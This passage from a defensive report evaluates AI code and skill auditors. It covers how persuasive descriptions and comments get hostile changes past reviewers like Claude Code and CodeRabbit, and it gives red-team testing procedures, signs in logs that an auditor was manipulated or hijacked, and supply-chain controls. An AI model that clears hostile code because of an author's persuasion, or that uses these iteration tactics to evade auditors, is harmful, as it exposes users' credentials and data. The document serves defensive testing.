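### What removing the author's text restored

The researchers then removed the persuasive text from the successful changes and ran the reviews again. The table shows how many of these changes the reviewers still failed to reject, including a few with unclear verdicts.

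| Text removed before the review | Claude Code (17 changes) | CodeRabbit (16 changes) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 17 | 15 |
| Description | 5 | 11 |
| Description and commit message | 1 | 4 |
| Description and comments | 1 | 4 |
| Description, commit message and comments | 1 | 3 |

Removing the description restored detection in 16 of the 32 cases, and removing the commit message and comments as well restored it in 12 more. The remaining four changes still passed, but they had also passed with neutral text, so persuasion can't explain their approval. This is consistent with Mitropoulos and colleagues' conclusion that removal restored detection in all relevant cases.

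Three of the four passed because of a bug in CodeRabbit's pipeline. When the researchers simulated a fix for the bug, CodeRabbit rejected all three in every rerun. Without the neutral baseline, the researchers could have mistaken the bug's effect for successful persuasion.

Either the commit message or the comments could be enough to mislead CodeRabbit, so removing only some of the author's text is risky. The experiment did not let the attacker revise a change against a reviewer that saw only code. Removing the author's text is also not fully possible for skills, because the auditor has to read SKILL.md.

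### A test procedure

A company or marketplace can test its own auditor as follows:

1. Collect hostile skills and make a harmless twin of each, with the same layout, length and purpose but without the harmful part. A person checks the twins for unrelated flaws.
2. Divide the pairs at random into practice items and held-out items. Nobody uses the held-out items to tune the auditor or develop attacks.
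3. Run the auditor on every item with neutral descriptions and comments. This is the baseline.
4. Add the same fixed persuasive text to both members of each pair and run them again. If the auditor flags more of the harmless twins, it may be reacting to the text alone.
5. Repeat each run several times with the same settings. Record how often the verdict changes and whether any run cleared a hostile item.
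6. Give an independent red team, people who play the attacker, the held-out hostile items and a fixed number of attempts at each.
7. Confirm that every revised skill still does its harm. A skill that passes because the red team broke it is not a failure of the auditor.
8. Repeat the test after any change to the model, prompt, settings or tools.

The attacker's success rate in steps 4 and 6 should include only hostile items that the auditor caught at baseline. Wu and Nita-Rotaru scored attacks this way because an attacker does not need to hide a flaw that the detector already misses. The report should still give the baseline misses as a separate figure.

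Held-out items show whether an attack works beyond the examples used to develop it. *Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations*, from the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), describes such a test. CAISI's red team developed attacks on one set of tasks and tried them on another, where they succeeded 81% of the time, compared with 11% for the strongest existing attack. The model tested was a 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, so the method is more useful today than the percentages. Once a red team has worked on a held-out item, the company should move that item to the practice set.

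### Choosing the red team and its budget

The red team should include people as well as programs. In a subset of the tests by Nasr and colleagues, an automated search found a successful attack in 69% of cases, while human participants collectively succeeded in all of them. The team should know how the auditor works and should not report to whoever built it.

In *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?*, Dziemian, Lin and colleagues (2026) describe a public competition they ran, which is a useful template for testing an auditor. The 464 participants made about 272,000 attempts against 13 models, and 8,648 succeeded. The researchers hid the models' names so that participants would not favour a famous target, removed duplicate attacks, and in most scenarios used a program to check whether the agent had made the harmful tool call. Success rates ranged from 0.5% to 8.5%.

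For every model, successes grew roughly in proportion to attempts, so more attempts would probably have produced more successes. A count of successful attacks is therefore nearly meaningless without the number of attempts. A few skilled participants also had a disproportionate influence on the results, so a weak red team can make an auditor look strong.

The team should group its successful attacks by technique. Zorz (2026), in *Your AI red team may be finding the same prompt injection thousands of times over*, warns that many successes can be the same attack repeated. If 28 successes all use one technique, the company may have only one problem to fix.

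### Retesting after every change

A small change in settings can matter as much as a new model. Help Net Security's *Frontier AI models collapse under multi-turn AI attacks, Cisco finds* (2026) reports that switching on reasoning in Grok 4.1 Fast lowered attackers' success rate in extended conversations by more than 40 percentage points. Those attacks were jailbreaks, so the effect may not be the same size in audits.

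The setting can also change without anyone noticing. Gray Swan found that some earlier runs it had labelled "without thinking" had used reasoning, because a default in Anthropic's programming interface had changed. The test log should record the settings actually used, which may differ from those the testers intended.

It should also record which model answered. In Anthropic's tests, a classifier for cyber-related content redirected many requests from Claude Fable 5.1 to the older Opus 4.8. All the successful attacks in Fable 5.1's coding results came on requests that Opus 4.8 answered, and none succeeded in the 2,826 requests that Fable 5.1 answered during the stronger test. An auditor regularly reads hostile code, so it may well trigger such a classifier, and the company could then be relying on a model it did not choose.

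A repaired auditor needs retesting on harmless items as well as hostile ones. *CAITLYN* (2026) describes a system in which agents write detection rules for new injection attacks. A rewriting agent that could read the rules and make up to five queries per attack got 38 rewritten attacks past them. After one more round of rule-writing, the rules caught all 38, but the false alarm rate rose from 0.4% to 2.0%. The rewriting agent did not get to try again against the updated rules, so this result is little evidence that they would stop new rewrites.

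### A worked set of results

Suppose a marketplace tests its auditor on 80 held-out pairs. The auditor catches 72 of the hostile skills at baseline. The red team then gets 20 attempts at each of 40 skills chosen at random from those 72. The figures are invented. Each 95% interval uses the Wilson method, which works reasonably well for small samples and for rates near 0% or 100%.

| Measure | Count | Rate | 95% interval |
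|---|---|---|---|
| Hostile skills flagged at baseline | 72 of 80 | 90% | 81–95% |
| Harmless skills flagged at baseline | 4 of 80 | 5% | 2–12% |
| Harmless skills flagged with fixed persuasive text | 9 of 80 | 11% | 6–20% |
| Caught skills that fixed persuasive text got cleared | 4 of 72 | 6% | 2–13% |
| Caught skills that the red team got cleared on the first attempt | 6 of 40 | 15% | 7–29% |
| The same, within 5 attempts | 17 of 40 | 43% | 29–58% |
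| The same, within 20 attempts | 28 of 40 | 70% | 55–82% |
| Red-team skills that led to a tool call outside the brief | 0 of 40 | 0% | 0–9% |

The auditor stops 90% of hostile skills in the baseline test but only about 27% against this red team, which gets 70% of the skills caught at first past the auditor within 20 attempts. The red team's success rate was still rising between the fifth attempt and the twentieth, so it could exceed 70% with more attempts.

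The last row does not rule out a hijack, because with only 40 skills, a true rate of several percent could easily produce no cases. NIST's *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* warns that common ways of reporting benchmark results may not quantify this kind of uncertainty.

Auditing 80 skills five times each gives 400 verdicts but still a sample of only 80 skills, so an interval calculated as if there were 400 different skills would be too narrow. Even a correctly calculated interval reflects only the uncertainty from which skills happened to be sampled, and doesn't account for a more capable attacker.

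The marketplace should report both the share of attempts that succeed and the share of skills that pass at least once. In the test with the stronger Shade, an added safeguard lowered the share of successful attempts against Opus 5 from 90.93% to 18.21%, but at least one attack still succeeded in every scenario. The safeguard would slow an attacker who has few attempts but might not stop one who has 200.

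The report should also give results for each kind of harm, since an average can hide a serious weakness. CAISI repeated five hijacking tasks 25 times each, and the average attack success rate rose from 57% to 80%. Success rates differed widely between the tasks, which ranged from sending a harmless email to running a malicious script.

To compare two versions of the auditor, the marketplace should give both the same skills and count the verdicts that change in each direction. Suppose a new prompt reduces the red team's successes from 28 to 22. If six skills went from cleared to caught and none went the other way, the improvement is probably real (p = 0.03 in McNemar's test). If nine went from cleared to caught and three from caught to cleared, chance could easily explain the difference (p = 0.15). The red team also needs to make new attempts against the new version, because replaying its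 old attacks would make this a fixed test again.

### Signs of manipulation in the logs

The marketplace can learn the signs of manipulation from the red-team exercise's logs and watch for them in real audits, though none of these signs proves an attack.

| Sign | How to look for it | Possible innocent cause |
|---|---|---|
| A clearance repeats the author's wording | Compare phrases in the auditor's reasons with the skill's comments and prose | The author's description is accurate |
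| The auditor requests a tool call outside the brief | Log every request, including those the sandbox refuses | The auditor is following up a real lead |
| A finding disappears once the auditor sees the comments | Compare the reading of the code alone with the reading of the complete file | A comment led the auditor to code it had overlooked |
| Repeated runs give different verdicts | Rerun a sample of clean reports | The case is borderline |
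| A new submission changes the prose but leaves the code alone | Compare the parsed code with earlier submissions from any account | An honest author is answering a question |

The first sign matters most for verdict manipulation. In several of the approvals that Mitropoulos and colleagues describe, the reviewer accepted the argument in the author's description. A reviewer who opens the cited code can quickly tell whether the argument is true. The second sign may mean the auditor was hijacked, so the company should discard its report and audit the skill again on a new machine, even if the sandbox blocked the call.

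A log without repeated submissions is weak evidence that no attacker has practised against the auditor. An attacker can practise on a private copy of the auditor and submit only the final version to the marketplace.

### Whether to hide the auditor's settings

Hiding the auditor's prompt, rules and explanations makes attacks harder, but secrecy alone seems to offer limited protection. Nasr and colleagues tested a defence called MELON, which relies partly on the attacker not knowing a hidden prompt. Their attack search succeeded 76% of the time without any knowledge of the defence and 95% with full knowledge.

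Withholding explanations may help more than withholding the prompt, given how much feedback improved the results against Claude Code and CodeRabbit. But an attacker who can run the same product privately gets the explanations anyway. Many open-source projects also publish their review configuration. Attackers can also benefit from practicing on a different model. According to CAISI's *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition*, attacks that worked on more robust models were particularly likely to work on less robust ones, though the reverse was not true.

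Secrecy also hurts honest authors. The developer of a password manager who is told only "rejected" can't tell which behaviour to explain, and an author with an accidental flaw can't tell what to fix. In the earlier example of three combined checks, the any-alarm rule stopped 582 harmless skills. If the marketplace explained nothing, the developers of those skills would have to guess the reason or appeal, and its staff would have to answer the appeals. Outside researchers would also have a harder time finding and reporting weaknesses.

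A reasonable compromise is to tell authors what they need to repair a skill and withhold what mainly helps someone rewrite the persuasion:

| Information | Who should receive it |
|---|---|
| The audit questions and the rules for acceptable skills | Everyone |
| Each finding, with the line of code and the rule it breaks | The skill's author |
| The auditor's full reasoning | The marketplace's reviewers and red team |
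| Confidence scores and thresholds | The marketplace's reviewers and red team |
| The exact prompt | The marketplace's reviewers and red team |
| Held-out test items | The people who run the test; the red team only during its exercise |

Confidence scores are especially risky to reveal because they show an attacker whether a revision is closer to passing, even when the verdict stays the same. Whatever the marketplace withholds, it should test the auditor as though an attacker knew everything except the held-out items. If the auditor is safe only while its prompt is secret, one leak could remove the protection for every skill.

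The marketplace can also limit how much an author gains from each rejection. It can cap the number of automatic reviews and keep a finding open until the author changes the relevant code or a person accepts the explanation. Suppose the auditor tells the PDF skill's author that line 14 of fill_form.py sends data to an unapproved server. The author resubmits the skill with a longer justification in SKILL.md but leaves line 14 unchanged. A program compares the scripts, detects no change to the line, and sends the new justification to a person instead of asking the auditor for another verdict. Trivial edits could defeat an exact comparison, so the program should also check whether the script still sends the data.

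## Deciding what to allow after a clean report

A clean report lowers the chance that a skill is hostile, but the remaining chance depends on how common hostile skills were before the audit. Suppose a marketplace receives 10,000 skills, 1% of them hostile, and its auditor flags 90% of the hostile skills and 5% of the harmless ones.

| | Flagged | Cleared | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hostile | 90 | 10 | 100 |
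| Harmless | 495 | 9,405 | 9,900 |
| Total | 585 | 9,415 | 10,000 |

Only 15% of the flagged skills are hostile, because harmless skills far outnumber hostile ones and the auditor flags some of them by mistake. Ten of the cleared skills are hostile, or about one in 940.

Those figures assume that nobody has misled the auditor. In Cloudflare's experiment, 20 false comments lowered one model's detection rate from 90% to 67%. With the same drop here, the auditor would clear 33 hostile skills instead of 10, or about one in every 290 skills it clears. The marketplace might not notice, because the number of flagged skills would fall only from 585 to 562.

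A hostile skill gets a clean report with probability 1 − d, where d is the detection rate, and a harmless skill gets one with probability 1 − f, where f is the false alarm rate. A clean report therefore changes the odds that a skill is hostile as follows:

odds after = odds before × (1 − d) / (1 − f)

A clean report divides the odds that a skill is hostile by 9.5 if the auditor's detection rate is 90%, and by 2.9 if it is 67%. In the worked test results, the auditor stopped only about 27% of hostile skills after the red team's attacks. At that rate, a clean report divides the odds by only 1.3, so it is almost worthless.

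### How common hostile skills are

Estimates of the starting odds that a skill is malicious vary widely. VPNCentral's *OpenClaw adds VirusTotal scanning to block malicious ClawHub skills* reports that Koi Security reviewed all 2,857 skills on ClawHub by 1 February 2026 and found that 341 (11.9%) were malicious. Liu and colleagues confirmed that 0.16% of skills on two other registries were malicious. OpenClaw, the agent project that runs ClawHub, later published results for 67,453 skill versions, and its own auditor had rated 206 of them (0.31%) malicious.

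One campaign accounts for most of the gap. It produced 335 of the 341 malicious skills Koi found, and without it the rate would have been 0.24%. A single attacker who uploads in bulk can therefore sharply raise a marketplace's base rate within days.

The table treats each count as the true share of hostile skills and keeps the false alarm rate at 5%.

| Base rate | Flagged skills that are hostile (90% detection) | Hostile skills among those cleared (90% detection) | Hostile skills among those cleared (67% detection) |
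|---|---|---|---|
| 0.16% (Liu and colleagues) | 3% | 1 in 5,900 | 1 in 1,800 |
| 0.31% (OpenClaw) | 5% | 1 in 3,100 | 1 in 940 |
| 1% (worked example) | 15% | 1 in 940 | 1 in 290 |
| 11.9% (Koi Security) | 71% | 1 in 71 | 1 in 22 |

For a marketplace, the audit in the worked example is well worth running, because it keeps out 90 of 100 hostile skills and staff can remove the other 10 if someone reports them.

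A company that installs one skill on a sensitive machine can't average its losses over thousands of skills. Suppose a hostile PDF skill on the finance team's laptops would cost the company $2 million. If the chance that the skill is hostile is one in 940, the expected loss is about $2,100. At the lower detection rate, it is about $7,000. The marketplace's base rate of one in 100 would also be far too low if someone wrote the skill to attack this company.

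The company can reduce the possible loss as well as its probability. If running the skill on an isolated machine with no real bank details caps the damage at $20,000, the expected loss falls a hundredfold. This reduction holds even if the skill's author persuaded the auditor that the skill was safe.

### Why no auditor can sort every program

A better auditor would improve these figures, but there is a mathematical limit. Cohen (1984), in *Cure of Computer Viruses*, proved that no program can correctly sort all programs into viruses and harmless programs. In Cohen's definition, a virus is a program that infects other programs. The argument has five steps:

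1. Suppose there is a program D that can read any program and always correctly answers "virus" or "not a virus".
2. Someone can then write a program, CV, that runs D on CV itself. CV infects other programs if D answers "not a virus", and infects nothing if D answers "virus".
3. If D answers "virus", CV infects nothing, so D is wrong.
4. If D answers "not a virus", CV infects other programs, so D is wrong again.
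5. D cannot be right about CV, so a program that is always right cannot exist.

In *On the Impossibility of Virus Detection*, Evans derives this limit from Alan Turing's proof that no program can always tell whether another program will eventually stop. He notes that similar arguments extend beyond virus detection to almost any interesting behaviour. For example, no auditor can always determine whether a script will ever send out a password.

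The argument works only if D must choose between two answers. An auditor that may also answer "cannot tell" can give that answer for CV, and the company can refuse to install CV. If such an auditor cleared only programs it could prove harmless, it could in principle never clear a hostile one. It would also have to reject some harmless programs, and the practical question is how many.

ClawHub already rejects some files that would be hard for its scanners to analyze. Trail of Bits reports that ClawHub accepts only listed file types and no compiled programs or archives, which greatly restricts attacks without meaningfully limiting what skills can do. That rule would block the PDF skill's fontfix program before any model had to judge it. Trail of Bits proposed a similar strict mode for Cisco's scanner but acknowledges that this mode has no effect on persuasive text in a permitted file.

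Cohen also accepted that a defender might tolerate many false alarms and some misses to catch a large number of viruses, for instance by reporting any program that makes rare and risky requests too often. He warned that an attacker who knows the threshold can stay below it.

Another way to get around the limit set by the proof is to prevent an action instead of predicting it. No auditor can predict for every possible script whether it will contact a server, but no script can contact one from a machine without a network connection. Evans makes a similar point with a program that redirects every file change to a temporary copy and then destroys the copy. It is hard to block harmful actions without also blocking useful ones, such as a PDF skill saving a file.

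Cohen's proof therefore rules out perfect sorting but does not show how often a real auditor will fail. Many of the failures researchers have measured in AI auditors have a more ordinary cause. The false assurances in Liu and Gao's experiment, for instance, contradicted code the model had been given.

### Who checks the scanner

Even a sound inspection can fail if someone has tampered with the inspector's tools. Thompson (1984), in *Reflections on Trusting Trust*, made this argument about compilers, the programs that turn the source code people read into the machine code computers run:

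1. People check source code, but the computer runs what the compiler produces from it.
2. Someone can alter a compiler so that it adds a back door whenever it compiles the login program.
3. The same person can make the compiler add these alterations to every new compiler that it compiles.
4. That person can then restore the compiler's original source code. The compiled version still contains the alterations and passes them on.
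5. The source code of both programs is now clean, but the login program still has a back door. Reading source code therefore can't prove that a program is safe.

Thompson concluded that you can't trust code you did not totally create yourself. An audit depends on a lot of such code, including the scanner, the language model and the parser that separates comments from code.

With skills, an attacker doesn't need anything as subtle as an altered compiler. Snyk's *Why Your “Skill Scanner” Is Just False Security (and Maybe Malware)* (2026) describes SkillGuard, a skill on ClawHub that its author advertised as a scanner for other skills. Snyk found that it tried to install a harmful program disguised as an update. ClawHub has removed SkillGuard, but Snyk says hundreds of users had already installed it.

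Snyk also tested Skill Defender, a scanner that VirusTotal, a malware-checking service, had correctly rated as benign. Skill Defender cleared a test skill that Snyk had written to leak a computer's name, then rated itself as dangerous, with 20 findings. It looks for fixed phrases, and its own files contain the list. VirusTotal's rating meant only that Skill Defender was not malware, but a user could easily have taken it as a sign that the scanner worked.

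Snyk sells a competing scanner and promotes it in the same article, so its choice of examples may not be representative. Snyk's scanner also missed most of the altered skills in the test by Kim and colleagues. The SkillGuard case still shows that a company should not get its auditor from the marketplace it wants to audit.

Thompson's conclusion, taken literally, would rule out almost all computing, because nobody writes all their own software. David A. Wheeler, in *Fully Countering Trusting Trust through Diverse Double-Compiling* (2009), argues that the real problem was the lack of a practical way to verify a compiler independently. Wheeler's method, in the simple case of a compiler that normally compiles itself, works like this:

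1. A second, independent compiler compiles the suspect compiler's source code.
2. The resulting program compiles the same source code again.
3. The tester compares this second result with the suspect compiler. If they are identical, bit for bit, the suspect compiler matches its source code.

The two compilers may produce different machine code in the first step, but the results should behave the same way and so produce identical output in the second. An attacker would have to subvert both compilers to escape detection, and the defender can choose the second one after the attack. A match doesn't prove that the source code is harmless, so somebody still has to read it.

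The second compiler must be independent for the same reason that two auditors should fail in different ways. Developers of the GNU Mes compiler got identical results on three operating systems with three versions of GCC. Wheeler considers this useful but limited evidence, because the systems shared many components.

Another approach is to reduce what people must take on trust. *The Full-Source Bootstrap* describes how the developers of Guix, a system for building and installing software, traced more than 22,000 packages back to a 357-byte program, which is small enough for a person to check by hand. The build still relies on a 25-megabyte program to start the process and on the Linux kernel, so the developers have not finished.

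A company can't treat a hosted language model this way. It has no readable source code from which to rebuild the model, and a false comment could mislead even a perfect copy. The company can still base the final decision on parts small enough to check, such as the program that computes hashes, the list of permitted file types and the rule that blocks network access. It can also test the auditor on skills whose correct verdicts are known and run it in confinement, which would have kept SkillGuard from reaching any passwords.

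### Comparing the policies

The main policies do different things to the 10,000 skills in the example.

| Policy | Effect | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Block every flagged skill | Keeps out 90 hostile skills and 495 harmless ones | The 10 hostile skills with clean reports get through |
| Send every flagged skill to a person | Allows the marketplace to publish most of the 495 harmless skills | Takes about 98 hours at 10 minutes per skill, and the same 10 get through |
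| Allow cleared skills with narrow permissions | Limits what the 10 missed skills can do | Some useful skills need broad permissions |
| Admit skills only from curated sources | Lowers the share of hostile skills before the audit | Offers fewer skills, and an attacker may deceive the curator |

When OpenClaw announced its partnership with VirusTotal, it said ClawHub would automatically approve skills with a benign verdict, put a warning on suspicious ones and block downloads of malicious ones. The catalogue skills.sh takes a milder approach to malicious skills. According to VPNCentral's *Trail of Bits says AI skill scanners … can be bypassed*, it hides them from search results and leaderboards, which may not protect someone who follows a direct link.

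A large marketplace can't simply block or review everything its scanners flag. At OpenClaw, SkillSpector, one of the three scanners whose results feed into the final verdict, flagged 48.7% of the 67,453 skill versions. OpenClaw displays those findings as advice and does not block skills because of them. The final verdict was "suspicious" for 25,504 versions. At 10 minutes each, reviewing those would take one person about 4,250 hours, or more than two years of full-time work. Adding a warning label takes much less work, but users may learn to ignore a label that appears on more than a third of the catalogue.

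If people review only flagged skills, they will miss the hostile ones that got clean reports. For a sensitive installation, someone should therefore read the skill even if the auditor cleared it. VPNCentral reports that Cisco's own documentation calls human review essential for high-risk uses. If reviewers read the code before seeing the auditor's verdict, they should be less tempted to agree with it.

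Narrow permissions limit what a skill can do, whatever the auditor's verdict. The company could let the PDF skill read one folder of forms and write to another, give it no network connection, and keep the email skill out of the same session. A hostile PDF skill could not then send the suppliers' bank details anywhere, but it could still write a wrong account number into a form, so someone has to compare the number with the supplier's record before the company pays.

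Curation can be as effective as a good scanner. If one in 1,000 skills in a curated collection is hostile, installing one without a scan is about as safe as installing a cleared skill from the marketplace in the example, where one in 940 cleared skills is hostile. Scanning the curated collection as well, with a scanner that detects 90% of hostile skills, would reduce the hostile share of cleared skills to about one in 9,500. Persuasive comments could weaken that scan, but they would not change how many hostile skills the collection held.

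Trail of Bits recommends that organisations maintain their own catalogues, drawn from trusted open-source collections, including one that it publishes. It notes that Anthropic lets organisations manage which plug-ins their staff can use. A catalogue offers no more protection than a public scanner if its curator merely copies whatever the scanner clears.

### Pinning, signing, rescanning and revocation

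A clean report describes one version of a skill on the day of the audit. *Securing the AI Agent* (2026) warns that an attacker can poison a skill before publication or change it silently in an update. An attacker can therefore get a clean report for a harmless version and add the attack later.

Version pinning prevents this by restricting the agent to the exact version the company approved. *SoK* (2026), a survey of agent skills, recommends it because a compromised update would otherwise spread automatically to everyone who follows the latest version. The company can record the hash of each file in a lockfile, a list that software checks before it loads anything. Pinning also delays security fixes, so someone has to review updates regularly. It covers only the files in the skill's folder, not web pages the skill reads.

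The author or marketplace can sign a skill by attaching a cryptographic signature that anyone can check. A valid signature shows who signed the files and that nobody has changed them since. Checking it would expose a stranger's altered copy of a well-known skill, provided the company knows which key the real publisher uses. A valid signature doesn't show that the skill is safe. Wheeler quotes a warning from the developers of Qubes, a security-focused operating system, that a trusted developer may turn malicious, be coerced or have a compromised laptop.

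*Formal Analysis and Supply Chain Security for Agentic AI Skills* (2026) treats signing as one signal among several. It adapts a four-level trust scale from ordinary software, ranging from basic information about a skill's origin to formal verification of its behaviour. A company could tie permissions to these levels, for example by running unsigned skills from unknown authors only in a sandbox.

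Rescanning is useful when the files or the scanner have changed. An update contains new material, so it needs a complete audit. Rescanning identical files can also help if the scanner can now detect a new threat, which is why ClawHub rescans all active skills every day. Running the same model on the same files again adds much less, because a comment that misled the model the first time will probably mislead it again.

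Revocation withdraws approval from a version that people may already be using. Removing a skill from the catalogue stops new downloads but leaves installed copies in place, as SkillGuard's users discovered. To revoke a skill fully, the marketplace has to publish its hash on a list of blocked versions, and users' agents have to check that list before loading a skill. The company also needs an inventory of which machines have the skill. It must replace any password or key the skill could have read, but revocation cannot recover data already stolen.

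How quickly the marketplace revokes missed skills greatly affects how many times they are installed. Suppose each of the 10 missed skills gains 20 installations a day. Revoking them after 30 days would allow 6,000 installations, while revoking them after three days would allow 600. Raising the detection rate from 90% to 99% but still taking 30 days would also allow 600. *SoK* recommends monitoring skills in use for unexpected tool calls and moving a skill that misbehaves to a lower level of trust, which could shorten the delay.

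| Measure | What it adds to a scan | What it cannot do |
|---|---|---|
| Version pinning | Keeps the approved files in use | Make a wrong verdict right |
| Signing | Identifies the signer and reveals later changes | Show that the signer is honest |
| Rescanning | Applies new knowledge and covers updates | Reliably correct a mistake that the same auditor has already made |
| Revocation | Stops further use of a skill after someone discovers the harm | Undo harm that has already happened |

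### How far to rely on an AI auditor

The AI Now Institute takes the strictest position. It advises against using agents that read untrusted material if they can run code or inform critical decisions, and it would keep AI agents out of cyber defence, national security and critical infrastructure.

This advice is sound where a single failure could endanger lives. Elsewhere, refusing to use an auditor can leave a company worse off. If the finance team would install the PDF skill anyway, a confined auditor that catches some hostile skills is better than no audit, as long as nobody relaxes other safeguards because of it.

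Trail of Bits thinks better scanners will help only "at the margins" and that marketplaces have the wrong model of trust. Its evidence is strong. It got test skills past the scanners used by ClawHub, Cisco and skills.sh, and devised three of its four skills in less than an hour. It says this was partly because an attacker can keep trying a skill on an unchanging scanner until it passes.

Scanning helps only "at the margins" against a patient attacker, but it helps more against bulk attacks. A scanner that recognised the one large campaign in Koi's audit would have removed 98% of the malicious skills found on ClawHub. The attackers could then have adapted, but only with more work.

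Marketplaces mostly present scanning as one layer of protection. OpenClaw calls its VirusTotal scans "not a silver bullet" and tells users that "a clean scan doesn't mean a skill is safe". The evidence supports this warning, yet OpenClaw automatically approves every skill that gets a benign verdict. Approval may be reasonable as a condition for publishing a skill, but users should not treat it as a reason to install one.

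AI laboratories are more optimistic, mainly about AI review of their own code. *How the Claude Code team does code review* (Wang, with Addy Osmani and Morgan Westlee Lunt, 2026) reports that AI agents now do most of the reading in the Anthropic team's code reviews. Several agents look for bugs, others vote on each finding, and a separate security review follows. An unresolved finding from either review blocks the change. Between June and September 2026, the number of accepted changes more than doubled, while the share the team later had to reverse fell by more than 40%.

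People still approve the riskier changes. @IT's *「まだPRで疲弊してるの？」 1日3万の変更をさばくAnthropicが明かす、差し戻し40％減のコードレビュー術*, a Japanese summary of the post, lists the levels of approval. A low-risk change, such as new documentation, needs no human approval once it passes the automated checks. An ordinary product change needs approval from one person, and the riskiest code needs approval from two. New features go to Anthropic's own staff first, and the team can switch them off quickly.

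The results are encouraging but don't isolate the effect of AI review, because the team also invested in faster ways to undo mistakes, and the models that write the code may have improved. The number of reversals also reflects only the problems that somebody noticed. Above all, these changes come from the team's own engineers and agents, and the team can reverse a faulty one within minutes. If a stranger's skill steals a key, the attacker still has the key after the skill is deleted.

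OpenAI's *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2025) argues for automated review on the grounds that agents now write more code than people can check thoroughly, but it presents such review as one monitor among several. Anthropic's *Making frontier cybersecurity capabilities available to defenders* (2026) likewise describes a tool that looks for vulnerabilities and suggests repairs but leaves people to review them.

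These positions conflict less than they seem to, because they concern different losses. A software team that can reverse its mistakes can let an auditor approve routine changes. A marketplace can use an auditor to reduce the number of hostile skills it publishes. A company with sensitive data can use an auditor to find reasons to reject a skill, but it needs more than a clean report before accepting one.

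### Three installations

The table applies this to three cases. In each, a confined auditor has read every file and reported no problems.

| | Style guide for public blog posts | PDF skill for the finance team | Maintenance skill for a power station |
|---|---|---|---|
| Setting | A disposable sandbox with no credentials, private files or network connection | Staff laptops and forms with suppliers' bank details | An agent that can change settings in the control system |
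| Worst likely result | Bad text, which an editor would see | Stolen bank details or a payment to the wrong account | Damaged equipment or danger to people |
| Decision after the clean report | Install | Hold until a security specialist has read both files | Do not install |
| Source | Any marketplace that removes known malware | A curated collection if it has a suitable skill; otherwise the specialist's review has to be enough | No source is sufficient |
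| Permissions | The draft and the style guide only | One input folder, one output folder, no network and no email skill in the same session | None |
| Extra check | The editor reads each post before publication | A person compares account numbers with the supplier's records before payment | Engineers keep using their existing procedures |
| Updates | Scan each new version automatically | Pin the approved version and repeat the whole review for any update | None |
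| If the skill later proves hostile | Delete the sandbox and check recent posts | Remove the skill from every laptop, replace exposed passwords and check recent payments | Confirm that nobody installed it |
| What would change the decision | Access to unpublished documents or passwords would call for the finance team's rules | An unread file or a "cannot tell" about network access would keep the skill on hold | A disconnected simulator with invented data could follow the style guide's rules, if its results never guide the real plant |
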